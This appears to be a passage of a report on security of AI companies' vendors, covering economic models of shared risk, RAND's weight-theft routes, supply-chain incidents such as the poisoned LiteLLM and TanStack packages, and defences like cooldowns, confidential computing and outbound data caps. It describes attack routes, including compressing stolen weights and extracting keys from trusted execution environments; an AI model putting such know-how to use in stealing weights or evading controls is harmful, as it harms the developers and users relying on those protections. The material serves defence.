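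A system that is only as secure as its weakest link becomes under-protected when one party has much less to lose than the others, as a vendor often does when a client's secrets leak. Varian finds that even in such a system, if all parties have the same costs and stakes, the effort they choose voluntarily can also be the best for the group. If costs differ, adding parties also makes the system less reliable, because each newcomer may be the one that finds security most expensive.

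Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI company shares secrets with 20 vendors. Each has a 3% chance of a breach in any year, and the breaches are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 get through the year safely is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 46%. If the company also has a 5% chance of being breached directly, the total comes to 48%. It could try to reduce this in several ways:

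| Change | Chance of a breach at the company or a vendor |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| The company cuts its own risk from 5% to 1% | 46% |
| Every vendor halves its risk to 1.5% | 30% |
| The company uses 10 vendors instead of 20 | 30% |

Even if nobody could break into the company itself, the total risk would still be 46%. Dropping half the vendors reduces it about as much as persuading all of them to halve their risk, and the company can do it without anyone's consent. But the remaining vendors may then each hold more of the company's information.

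Unlike in Varian's model, an improvement at any vendor helps in this calculation, even if another vendor is worse. It best describes thieves who take whatever they come across, such as the group that poisoned LiteLLM and waited to see who installed it. A patient spy who tests all 20 vendors and picks the easiest is closer to the weakest-link case.

If all 20 vendors depended on the same program and every breach came through it, the chance of at least one breach in a year would fall to 3%, but all 20 vendors would be breached together. The average number of breached vendors per year would still be 0.6.

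### When rivals share a vendor

Suppose four AI companies each use a different vendor, again with a 3% risk. The chance that all four lose secrets in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all use the same vendor, that chance rises to 3%. Each company's own risk is 3% either way, so none has an obvious reason to object to sharing.

That risk may rise above 3%, because a vendor with four clients is a more attractive target. Varian also models a contest between one attacker and one defender. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's. Otherwise the attacker keeps going even when the defender does everything it can. Three extra clients could multiply what the attacker stands to gain while adding much less to what the vendor would lose. If this raised the vendor's risk to 6%, every client's risk would double.

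A large shared vendor can also afford a better security team than four small vendors can, so sharing could make a client safer if the vendor spends enough of the extra revenue on security.

### When protection stops paying

Others' weak security can also make a company's own protection less worthwhile. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines that can each check their own passengers' bags for bombs but not bags transferred from the other.

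In the paper's example, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening bags costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb in its own passengers' bags, so screening saves it 200 on average if the other airline also screens. If the other airline doesn't, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bag will destroy the plane regardless of the first airline's screening. This reduces the average saving to 180, which is less than screening costs.

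Each airline should therefore check bags if the other does, and not otherwise. It is stable for both to check or for neither to check, but the second outcome is much worse. Each airline pays 185 if both check and expects to lose 280 if neither does.

A secret is like the plane in this respect because a second leak of the same file usually adds little harm. If another vendor is likely to leak Larch's grading rules, Larch gains less from paying Quill to protect them. The comparison is weaker for vendors that hold different secrets, because a breach at one vendor doesn't endanger another's files unless it also exposes a way into the other's systems.

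The incentive to invest in protection is weaker for computer networks than for airlines, because a bomb destroys one plane but a virus can spread to every machine. With the same numbers, protecting one computer in a network of 20 would be worth only about 27 if the other 19 were unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal show that this value approaches zero as the network grows.

But a small incentive can be enough to change everyone's behaviour. A fine of just over 5 would make checking worthwhile for an airline even if the other did not check. In a later paper also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther look for the smallest group whose members could lead everyone else to invest by investing first. They find that this is also the cheapest group to persuade.

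A few large AI companies might be able to improve security across their vendors by acting together. Mercor, for example, gets most of its revenue from AI developers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all refused to use vendors that failed a common security test, most vendors would probably have to pass it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest something similar for airlines, whose trade association could require bag checks and let members refuse bags from airlines that skipped them. One client acting alone may not be enough, since Mercor kept growing after Meta paused work with it.

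### How much should a vendor spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. They define the expected loss as the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. Spending on security reduces the chance of a breach, but each dollar helps less than the one before. The company should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

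With one set of their numbers, the expected loss without extra security is $400,000. Spending $100,000 on security halves that loss, saving $200,000. Spending another $100,000 would save only about $67,000 more. The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of curves relating security spending to risk, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. This figure is easy to misuse as a general rule, because the proof assumes that a company can buy security in small amounts with no fixed costs, and the model leaves out catastrophic losses, such as those involving national security. Relaxing one of the model's conditions can raise the ceiling as high as 100%.

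Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is sometimes not worth protecting. Their example is a company's plan to sell part of its business. So many people may know about the plan that preventing a leak would cost too much. Instructions that thousands of temporary workers must read could also cost too much to protect. If so, Larch would do better to keep its most valuable methods out of those instructions than to pay Quill to guard them.

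This calculation counts only the spender's own losses, so a vendor may spend too little on protecting other people's secrets. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a security control costs a vendor $2 million a year and cuts its risk of a breach from 10% to 4%. The vendor would lose $20 million in a breach, so the control reduces its expected loss by only $1.2 million, and the vendor sensibly declines to buy it. Its clients would lose another $200 million, so the same control would reduce their expected loss by $12 million. Together, the vendor and its clients give up $13.2 million in expected benefits to save $2 million.

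### Changing the vendor's choice

Liability would make the vendor bear some of its clients' losses. The control pays for itself if the vendor stands to lose more than $33.3 million in a breach. It already stands to lose $20 million, so it would need to owe its clients another $13.3 million, less than 7% of their losses.

However, the clients have to prove where the leak came from. If they could do that for only one breach in five, they would need to recover about $67 million each time to have the same effect, and the vendor might not have the money. Kunreuther and Heal point to the same difficulty in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, where investigators spent many months establishing which bag had carried the bomb and where it came from. Stolen files can be even harder to trace, and the vendor pays nothing if nobody notices the theft.

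If the vendor had to pay for everything, the client would expect full compensation and have less reason to protect its own copy, but in the weakest-link case both copies need protection. Varian therefore recommends that a party pay only if its care fell below a set standard. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, similarly concludes that software vendors under full liability spend too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage, and that a minimum standard combined with partial liability can correct this.

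A subsidy looks cheaper, since the clients only have to cover the vendor's shortfall of $0.8 million. If ten clients have $20 million each at stake, each gains $1.2 million from the control. Any one of them could pay the full $0.8 million and still benefit, but each would prefer a competitor to pay, which is the free-rider problem. In Varian's model, when one party's effort can protect everybody, only the party with the most to gain for its money makes any effort. If 20 clients have $10 million each at stake instead, each gains only $0.6 million, so none would pay the full amount alone.

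A client can make the control a condition of its contract and refuse to send work until the vendor installs it. This avoids the need to prove who caused a breach. The vendor should agree if the client's business brings in more than $0.8 million a year in profit. At a 10% profit margin, the client would have to spend more than $8 million a year. The vendor would probably recover part of the control's cost through higher prices. The client must be able to check that the control works and be willing to leave the vendor, but OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor running after the breach.

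A contract condition is probably the most practical of these remedies for the largest AI companies, which have the spending power and staff to inspect a vendor. Small clients have neither, so they depend on what the large companies demand of vendors.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

The economic models take the chance of a breach as given, but estimating it requires knowing who might attack and how. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a framework for this, which later researchers have extended. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and US national security officials, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. The report cites evidence that most of these methods have been used in practice.

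RAND then divided attackers into five grades by their resources and skill:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who look for easy targets
3. organised criminals and insiders
4. leading state intelligence services in their ordinary operations
5. the most capable states when the target is a top priority

Experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each route against an ordinary technology company with only basic security. Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes what a company would need to stop attackers of the same-numbered grade. If a route scored above 1 for criminals, the third grade, but not for weaker attackers, the defence against it belongs in SL3. Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for states.

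The ratings summarise the opinions of experts, who agreed more about weak attackers than about states. RAND also thinks the ratings may be too low, partly because intelligence services use methods the public has never seen. A level therefore describes a set of precautions and does not guarantee that an attacker of that grade will fail.

Vendors appear most clearly under supply chain attacks, in which an attacker goes through the services and equipment an AI company uses, the outside code it builds into its own, or the vendors with access to its information. The Mercor breach seems to have combined the last two of these routes, since attackers used tampered code to reach a vendor that held clients' information.

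Attackers can also exploit contractors through routes that RAND lists elsewhere. They can steal a less secure copy of sensitive data, and much of what a data vendor holds is such a copy. They can also place a candidate in a job, as North Korean IT workers did. A company that treated contractor security only as a matter of tampered software would overlook both routes.

RAND's 2024 report, however, covers only the theft of weights and recommends measures for AI developers themselves. It excludes training data partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it, and so do not fully control it. This scope makes sense for a study of weights, but it leaves out most of what a data vendor could lose.

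### What researchers added in 2025 and 2026

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) partly filled this gap by applying RAND's method to the know-how behind AI models. Drawing on 20 experts, it identified 44 attack routes and defined five matching levels of protection. An organisation can choose different levels for its weights and its know-how.

Know-how is harder to contain than model weights. A training method may fit into a few sentences, and many people need to know it to do their jobs, whereas a leading model's weights take up a great deal of storage and most staff never need to copy them. The experts considered theft through people highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. The risk grows with the number of employees or contractors who work with a method.

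Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central principle, under which each person and system should hold only part of the know-how. The measures become much more disruptive at the higher levels.

| Level of protection for know-how | Main measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and common industry practice | Small |
| 3 | Formal rules on who may see which data, insider-threat programmes, divided networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but manageable for an ordinary company |
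| 4 and 5 | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication, suppliers who each know only part of the work | Severe; may need government help |

A vendor that recruits thousands of people to work from home probably could not reach level 4 without becoming a different kind of business. An AI company that wants that much protection for a method would have to keep the work in-house or give the vendor a task that does not reveal the method.

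Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets from their definition of know-how. Grading rules and labelling methods seem to fit it, but neither of the two RAND reports directly covers the finished training data that vendors sell.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which asked 53 researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security research, suggests why progress on suppliers has been slow. Respondents considered supply-chain integrity and access control highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. Many areas received only a handful of ratings, so the results are a rough guide. Respondents may also have been thinking more of tampered software and hardware than of labelling firms.

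*AI Security Priorities* ranks the field's most urgent tasks, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. None of the ten tasks it rates most important is specifically about contractors, but several would help. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance, and ways to audit AI companies' security ranked seventh. Incident response plans adapted to AI's complicated supply chains ranked third for value for money.

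The agenda also calls for public investment in protection that no single company can justify commercially. This matches the economic argument, because the vendor in the second illustration turned down a control that was worth far more to others than it cost. But employees of Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, helped write the agenda, and they acknowledge that the company could profit from the recommendations. This is a reason to be cautious about how highly the agenda ranks audits, although the theory also supports outside checks.

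### Where the weakest-link argument fails

The AI company itself is sometimes easier to steal from than its contractors. Linwei Ding was a Google employee, and many AI companies have left keys in their own public code. If Larch does the same, better security at Quill will do little to protect it.

The argument also fails if each vendor holds only a fragment that is useless by itself. Suppose Larch divides a method among five vendors, each with a 3% annual risk of a breach, and a thief needs all five parts. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all five vendors are breached in the same year is about one in 41 million. This is Varian's best-shot case, because the method stays secret as long as the best-protected vendor is not breached.

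Dividing the method among five vendors raises the chance that at least one part leaks from 3% to 14%, so it only makes sense if single parts are worth little. Real methods rarely divide that way, and one good grading rule may help a competitor without the rest. If all five vendors use the same vulnerable program, a single attack could also collect every part. Varian's model predicts that only one party will make an effort in the best-shot case, so the other four vendors might neglect their security.

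Protection is also worth less for secrets that go out of date quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a stolen method that halves a rival's computing needs would save the rival about eight months of ordinary progress.

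Suppose a file is worth $10 million when Quill receives it, and a thief takes it on a random day in the following year. If the file loses half its value every eight months, the theft costs Larch $6.2 million on average. If it loses half every two months, the average is $2.4 million, so Larch should be willing to pay only about a quarter as much to protect it as to protect a file that keeps its value all year.

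Credentials are an exception. Their owner can cancel them quickly, but a thief may first use one to copy something that stays valuable for much longer, as happened to Cursor.

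## Technical protection and what it would have stopped

If Mercor's account of its breach is right, the company would probably have avoided the LiteLLM malware by waiting a day before installing updates. No technical measure works that well against a labeller who sells a grading guide, because labellers have to read the guide to do their job. Most thefts fall between these extremes, and the best protection depends on how the thief gets in and how large the stolen file is.

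### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Most programs depend on packages that other people write and update. A team can fix the exact copy of each package in a lock file, which records a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. If someone alters the package, the checksum no longer matches and the installer rejects it. PyPI points out that a list of version numbers is not enough because it contains no checksums. A lock file protects only the company that keeps it. FutureSearch warns that if a data vendor publishes its own library, customers who install that library can still receive a poisoned package along with it.

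Teams have to update sometimes. A waiting period, or "cooldown", makes the installer ignore any version less than a few days old, which gives others time to find malware in it. The poisoned LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours and the poisoned Telnyx package for 3 hours 42 minutes, so a one-day wait would have kept both out. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten software supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week to infect anyone. A seven-day wait might not have stopped the other two.

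Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* says that waiting to install new releases would have prevented exposure to the LiteLLM ones, but it treats the attack on Trivy as a separate problem. The Trivy attackers moved existing release labels to different code, so an installer that checked only a release's age could have accepted that code as an old release. A checksum would have exposed the change.

The best direct evidence for waiting to install new packages comes from OpenAI. In May 2026, malware in TanStack, a set of free programming libraries, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers copied a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum release age after the Axios attack in March, but the two devices had not yet received the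 new settings. The company says those settings would have prevented the download. It has some interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe because the malicious package was new.

A waiting period takes very little effort to set up. Willison (2026) lists five package tools that added the option between October 2025 and February 2026, including npm and pip, the standard installers for JavaScript and Python, but uptake has been slower. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, a GitHub program that proposes updates. In the ten months after Dependabot gained a waiting period, 135 of them (9%) adopted it, and most chose seven days. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker. An AI company that wants its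 vendors to wait may therefore achieve more by giving them such a checker than by sending them advice.

The main disadvantage is that the wait also delays security fixes. Zenity's decoys recorded attacks on a LiteLLM flaw within five days of it becoming public, so a strict seven-day wait would have left the flaw unpatched while attackers were exploiting it. PyPI recommends scanning for known flaws alongside the wait, and Dependabot exempts security updates by default.

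Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people install first and get hacked. The LiteLLM case partly supports this, since FutureSearch noticed the malware when it crashed an engineer's machine. But security researchers also scan new packages without needing a victim, and reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. If everyone waited a week, the scanners would have a week to work before anyone was at risk, but any malware they missed would then reach everyone at about the same time.

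### Short-lived credentials and separate build environments

PyPI offers Trusted Publishing as an alternative to stored credentials like those LiteLLM lost. The build platform confirms the identity of each release job, and PyPI issues a token that soon expires. LiteLLM and Telnyx have switched since the attacks. Switching takes some engineering work, and only four build platforms support Trusted Publishing. LiteLLM was using CircleCI, which is not one of the four, and Dholakia and Jaff describe moving the project's publishing to GitHub.

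The TanStack attack shows the limits of this measure, because TanStack's release job already used short-lived tokens. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an article from the project behind a standard for tamper-resistant software builds, explains that the attackers got their code into the genuine release job, took a token while the job was using it and published immediately. They released 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The files carried valid certificates of origin because the real build system had produced them.

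Separate environments address this weakness. LiteLLM is dividing its build into four isolated parts: two kinds of tests, security scans and publishing. The SLSA project argues that a build platform meeting level 3 of its standard would also have blocked the TanStack route, because one job could not have altered files that a later job relied on. The project has an interest in promoting its standard, but its reasoning follows directly from how the attack worked.

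Isolation probably makes builds somewhat slower, since jobs can share fewer stored files. It also does not check the source code, so if an attacker persuades a project's maintainers to accept malicious code, an isolated system will still package it.

An alert might also have helped TanStack. Both jobs that released malicious packages failed because TanStack's own test caught a problem, but the packages had already been published. SLSA estimates that an alert for anything published by a failed job could have shortened the exposure by hours.

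### Keys limited by purpose and network

The owner of an access key can restrict which files it opens, what its holder may do with them, which network it works from and how long it lasts. If Fireworks needed only the latest batch of Cursor's coding records, a key limited to that batch would have given the thief far less data.

After the breach, Cursor applied network restrictions to more of its credentials. Such a restriction stops a thief from using a copied key on a computer outside the allowed network, but an intruder working inside the contractor's network would still pass the check. Adding an expiry date limits how long the key remains useful after the contractor has removed the intruder.

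The stolen Uber login opened only one area, so the intruder could not reach the company's other systems but could still reach the licence data in that area. In the Mythos case, checking each account's permissions would have kept the group out if the contractor's account was not authorised to use the model. If it was, a network restriction might still have kept out members connecting from home. A spending cap on each key would limit the bill when criminals resell access to a hijacked account.

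Companies can also limit where their servers send data. Wiz recommends giving AI gateways narrow permissions and, where possible, blocking their outbound connections. A server that could contact only approved addresses might still have installed the poisoned LiteLLM, but it could not have sent the stolen credentials to the attackers. This restriction works well for a server with a single function, but it is hard to apply to a programmer's laptop, which needs to reach much of the internet.

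Access to the most valuable assets should require approval from more than one person. Anthropic's May 2025 article *Activating ASL-3 protections* lists two-party authorization for access to model weights among its measures. This rule would be too slow for labelling thousands of answers a day, but it could apply when someone exports a vendor's entire archive.

Narrow keys take work to maintain. A company with five projects at each of 20 vendors needs at least 100 keys, and a job stops if its key is too narrow. Staff under pressure may then replace the key with a broader one and forget to change it back.

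### Fragments and disguised names

An AI company can also give each vendor or worker only part of a method. Suppose again that a project has 200 workers and each account has a 1% chance of being rented to an outsider. If everyone receives the full instructions, the chance that at least one outsider can read all of them is 87%. If the company splits the workers into ten groups of 20 and gives each group a different tenth of the instructions, the chance that any particular tenth leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. On average, outsiders would see 18% of the instructions instead of 87%.

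The chance that something leaks is still 87%, because the number of accounts has not changed. A lab that wanted the whole method could also rent accounts in every group. Some work cannot be divided this way. For example, a lawyer who sees only the rule about rent increases may misjudge a lease whose mistake is in the termination clause.

Disguising project names is a cheaper protection. If Quill knows the work only as "Project 41", a stolen folder list does not show that Larch is preparing a model for lawyers. The disguise helps less once someone opens the files, because a set of leases and a grading guide make the purpose obvious. Workers may also recognise a model from its style. The vendor's own working documents, such as the spreadsheet that Surge left open, need disguised names too.

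Unpredictable names would also have made Mythos harder to find, if the group really guessed its address from Anthropic's earlier names. But a hidden address is a weak substitute for checking permissions, because anyone who learns it can pass it on.

### Remote desktops

On a remote desktop, the worker's files and programs stay on the vendor's server, and the worker's own computer receives only a picture of the screen. The vendor can switch off downloading, printing and copying to other programs.

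In the lease example, Dana could no longer save the instructions to read on the train, and the second lawyer's laptop would not hold a copy. Getting the grading rules into a public chatbot would be harder, though Dana could still retype them. The time-tracking program might still capture the whole screen if it ran on Dana's laptop, so the vendor would have to move it to the remote desktop or remove it.

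A worker can photograph the screen, as in the TSMC case. The vendor could display a faint account number across every page so that a leaked photograph would show whose session it came from. This might deter workers who use their own names, but it would matter less to someone using a stolen identity.

Remote desktops also move the risk to the vendor's servers. If the archive that Lapsus$ claims to have copied from Mercor came from central systems, remote desktops would not have protected it. They need a steady connection, which workers in some countries may not have. They are probably still worthwhile for a vendor whose main problem is files scattered over thousands of home computers, provided the vendor protects its servers well.

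### Identity checks on remote workers

Ordinary background checks look mainly at criminal records and past jobs. An applicant using a stolen identity can pass both checks, since the real person may have an excellent record. *AI Security Priorities* expresses doubt that conventional checks can stop such applicants, citing the North Korean cases, some of which also involved AI-generated images.

Stricter vetting covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and susceptibility to pressure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, proposes five grades of vetting. The lowest grade has basic checks, and the top two include interviews with the person and their referees. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

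Such vetting may suit an engineer who administers a vendor's main database, but it is impractical for 40,000 freelancers, some of whom work on a project for a few days. A vendor could instead compare a live image of the freelancer with the account photograph at unpredictable times, and require that payments go to an account in the same name. These checks would make renting out a login harder but would not prevent it.

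A physical security key, which the worker plugs in to log in, has a similar effect. PyPI recommends these keys to programmers because they resist phishing. A worker can lend a key to someone in the same house, but not easily to a stranger on another continent. Laptop farms can get around this, because a helper can keep the key plugged into a hosted computer.

Identity checks also create data that can be stolen, such as the passports and interview videos that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor. A vendor that only needs to know whether someone passed could keep the result and delete the images, unless the law requires it to keep them.

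### Canary tokens in documents

Canary tokens, planted secrets like those in the Dragos experiment, can alert the owner to a thief but can't keep the thief out. If Cursor had put a few false credentials among its coding records, the thief might have tried one and set off an alarm before reaching the archived code. TeamPCP tested stolen keys quickly in other attacks, so a false key on an infected machine could also have warned Mercor several days before Lapsus$ announced the theft.

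Grading guides are harder to protect with such alarms because a thief can use a guide without logging in anywhere. A document can contain a hidden link that alerts its owner when someone opens the file. But *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the link fails if the reader is offline or a service strips out active content.

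Their alternative hides an identifier in the text itself, by varying the spaces, swapping letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets, or having a language model choose particular words. An AI service can look for the identifier before its model reads the document. In laboratory tests, the method recovered every identifier after ordinary copying and cleaning. After deliberate attempts to remove the identifiers, its strongest version recovered 97%, but when the hiding techniques were combined poorly, it recovered none.

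This could catch Dana pasting Larch's rules into a public chatbot, but only if the chatbot's maker agreed to check for Larch's identifiers. A thief who runs a model privately would avoid the check. The identifiers can also help trace leaks without relying on AI services. If each vendor receives a differently marked copy, a leaked document can show which vendor it came from, which would make it easier for a client to prove who was responsible.

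### Encrypted processing

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the machine can then read a model's weights and customers' prompts. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a protected area inside the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the area's memory with keys that the host's administrators never receive. Before sending anything secret, the customer asks the hardware for a signed record of the software running there, a step called attestation.

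Confidential computing is now fast enough for ordinary use. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on one server with the protection on and off. The protection made answering requests about 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software and 30 to 40% slower with standard settings. It made training on eight chips 10 to 13% slower.

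Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the many small instructions that the main processor sends to the AI chip. Each takes about 12 microseconds longer through an encrypted channel. In a simplified test that sent about 181 instructions at every step, protection made the work take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions in software cut that to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, which probably benefits if the slowdown looks small. They measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

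The protected areas in Intel's and AMD's processors can fail against someone with physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reports that a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted keys from these areas by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. With some of those keys, a dishonest host could run a customer's job without protection, even on Nvidia's AI chips, while the job still passed the customer's check that it was protected.

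AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because its technology is not designed to stop physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues treat this exclusion as a gap in commercial AI chips generally. Encrypted processing therefore protects much better against a remote intruder at a reputable host than against theft by the host's own staff.

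This protection could have helped against the intruder in the Dragos study who was apparently copying requests as they reached a provider. If the requests had stayed encrypted until they entered the protected area, the intruder would have collected unreadable data. But the protection doesn't cover readable copies of prompts that the software inside that area saves elsewhere. Protected chips would not have secured the prompt samples that Together AI kept in a separate repository.

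Encrypted processing also does not stop someone with a valid login, as in the Mythos case. It does little to protect labelling instructions, because workers have to read them. *AI Security Priorities* lists other obstacles to deployment, including managing large numbers of keys, the lack of a common attestation standard, and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without seeing inside the protected area.

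### Limits on outbound data

A company can also cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold its secrets. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. A 1-megabyte grading guide is a million times smaller and takes 0.8 seconds even at the slower speed.

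| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 10 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 25 years |
| Mercor's archive, as Lapsus$ claimed it | 4 TB | 8.9 hours | 37 days | 101 years |
| Mercor's user database, as claimed | 211 GB | 28 minutes | 2 days | 5.3 years |
| Grading guide | 1 MB | 0.008 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |

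An upload limit helps if copying the weights takes longer than noticing the theft. A security team has a reasonable chance of noticing an unusual transfer that lasts nine days, but a two-hour transfer may finish before anyone starts work. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can shorten the time by compressing the weights, though it still recommends limiting uploads. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size, for example, would cut 9.3 days to 2.3. A company should therefore set the limit lower than the uncompressed file size suggests, and apply it to the combined traffic on all outbound routes.

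But answers to customers have to go out too. If a word fragment takes four bytes and each user receives 50 fragments a second, a 10-megabit connection can serve about 6,250 people at once, ignoring all other traffic. That could be enough for a vendor testing an unreleased model, but far too little for a popular chatbot. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes heavily compressing the answers before sending them. Text generally compresses more than weights do, so the owner could lower the limit without cutting off as many users.

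In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits on outbound data as preliminary. It was watching for unusual transfers and expected to eventually lower the limits enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult. To introduce the limits, it had to find out where its data was going, which also helped it detect other problems.

Thiergart and colleagues would go further and build a physical cap on transfers into the boundary around the weights, which would hold even if other defences failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

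Limits therefore protect large files such as model weights, big datasets and video archives. They can also reduce the amount taken in a theft already under way. In the six days between the poisoned LiteLLM release and the Lapsus$ announcement, a 10-megabit-per-second cap would have let through at most 648 gigabytes, which is about a sixth of what the group claimed to have stolen but still enough for the entire user database.

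Limits on outbound bandwidth do almost nothing to protect grading guides, credentials or a description of a training method. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy out 108,000 guides in a day. Even at 10 kilobits per second, which is too slow for most work, one guide would take only 13 minutes. An inference provider that holds a lab's weights has good reason to use such a limit, but a data vendor needs to put more effort into controlling who can open its documents.

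### Slower research, watched workers and more vendors

Researchers may lose time to approvals, locked systems and missing context. *AI Security Priorities* warns that overly strict rules about staff can slow research and make a lab less attractive to talented people. This is a strong argument against applying every measure everywhere, but a much weaker one against the measures that would have broken the LiteLLM chain, because those mostly affect build systems and few researchers would notice them. A lab can reserve isolation and divided instructions for a few valuable methods. Introducing protection slowly also has drawbacks, as OpenAI found in May.

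Gig workers have more reason to object. Face checks, screen recording and locked desktops intrude on people who often work at home and have little power to refuse. Those who are paid by the task also lose money. A worker who logs in three times a day, five days a week, would lose half an hour of unpaid time each week to a two-minute check. A breach can also expose the data these tools collect. Workers suing Mercor say the breach there exposed screenshots and facial data.

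A vendor can reduce these burdens by paying workers for the time they take, recording activity only inside the remote desktop and deleting identity images quickly. These steps do not fully answer the objection, because the vendor can also use a security log to measure how fast someone works. It is fairer to limit what each worker could steal before adding more surveillance, since a labeller who never sees the whole grading guide needs less watching.

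Dividing work among more vendors creates more contracts and keys to manage and more ways for an intruder to get in. A company can avoid most of this by dividing the work among separate teams at one vendor, each with its own storage. This protects against rented accounts and careless workers, but an intruder who takes over the vendor's administrator account could still collect every part of the work.

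### Measures against incidents

"Judgement" marks a conclusion that no victim, test or technical account has directly confirmed.

| Measure | Would probably have stopped | Would have shortened or reduced | Would have missed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with checksums | Altered Trivy copies at LiteLLM; poisoned LiteLLM at Mercor | Number of other LiteLLM victims | Misuse of valid logins, as at Uber | How lock files work; judgement for Mercor |
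| Waiting period | TanStack malware at OpenAI; poisoned LiteLLM at Mercor | Number of other LiteLLM victims | Relabelled Trivy copies | OpenAI for its own case; judgement for Mercor |
| Short-lived credentials | Publication of the poisoned LiteLLM | Use of Cursor's stolen key | Theft of TanStack's token while in use | SLSA for TanStack; otherwise judgement |
| Separate build environments | Theft of LiteLLM's publishing credentials; the TanStack attack | Damage from other poisoned build tools | Stolen contractor logins | SLSA for TanStack; judgement for LiteLLM |
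| Keys limited by purpose and network | Use of Mythos, if the contractor's account did not need it | Losses at Cursor | Intruders inside an approved contractor's network | Judgement |
| Fragments and disguised names | None of the known cases for certain | What readers learned from Scale's and Surge's open files | Theft of Mercor's identity documents | Judgement |
| Remote desktops | Files saved on workers' own computers | Casual copying into chatbots | Photographs of TSMC's screens; theft from Mercor's servers | TSMC case for photographs; otherwise judgement |
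| Identity checks | Some North Korean applicants | Account rental | Linwei Ding, who used his own identity | Judgement |
| Canary tokens | None, since they only raise an alarm | Intrusions at Cursor and Mercor | Thieves who read documents without using planted secrets | Dragos's experiment for the method; judgement for both cases |
| Encrypted processing | Interception of requests at a provider, if they stayed encrypted until processing | Access by a host's administrators | Mythos; stored prompts at Together AI; physical attacks | Judgement, except for published physical attacks |
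| Outbound data limits | None of the known cases for certain | The claimed 4-terabyte theft from Mercor | Grading guides and credentials | Arithmetic for the times; judgement for Mercor |

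## Contracts, company commitments and law

An AI company can lock software versions and limit outbound data on its own machines, but it needs a vendor's agreement to do so on the vendor's machines. A contract can cover every kind of secret the vendor holds, although it binds only those who sign it. New AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois bind the largest developers, but the laws' security rules focus on model weights, which most data vendors never receive.

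### Contract terms

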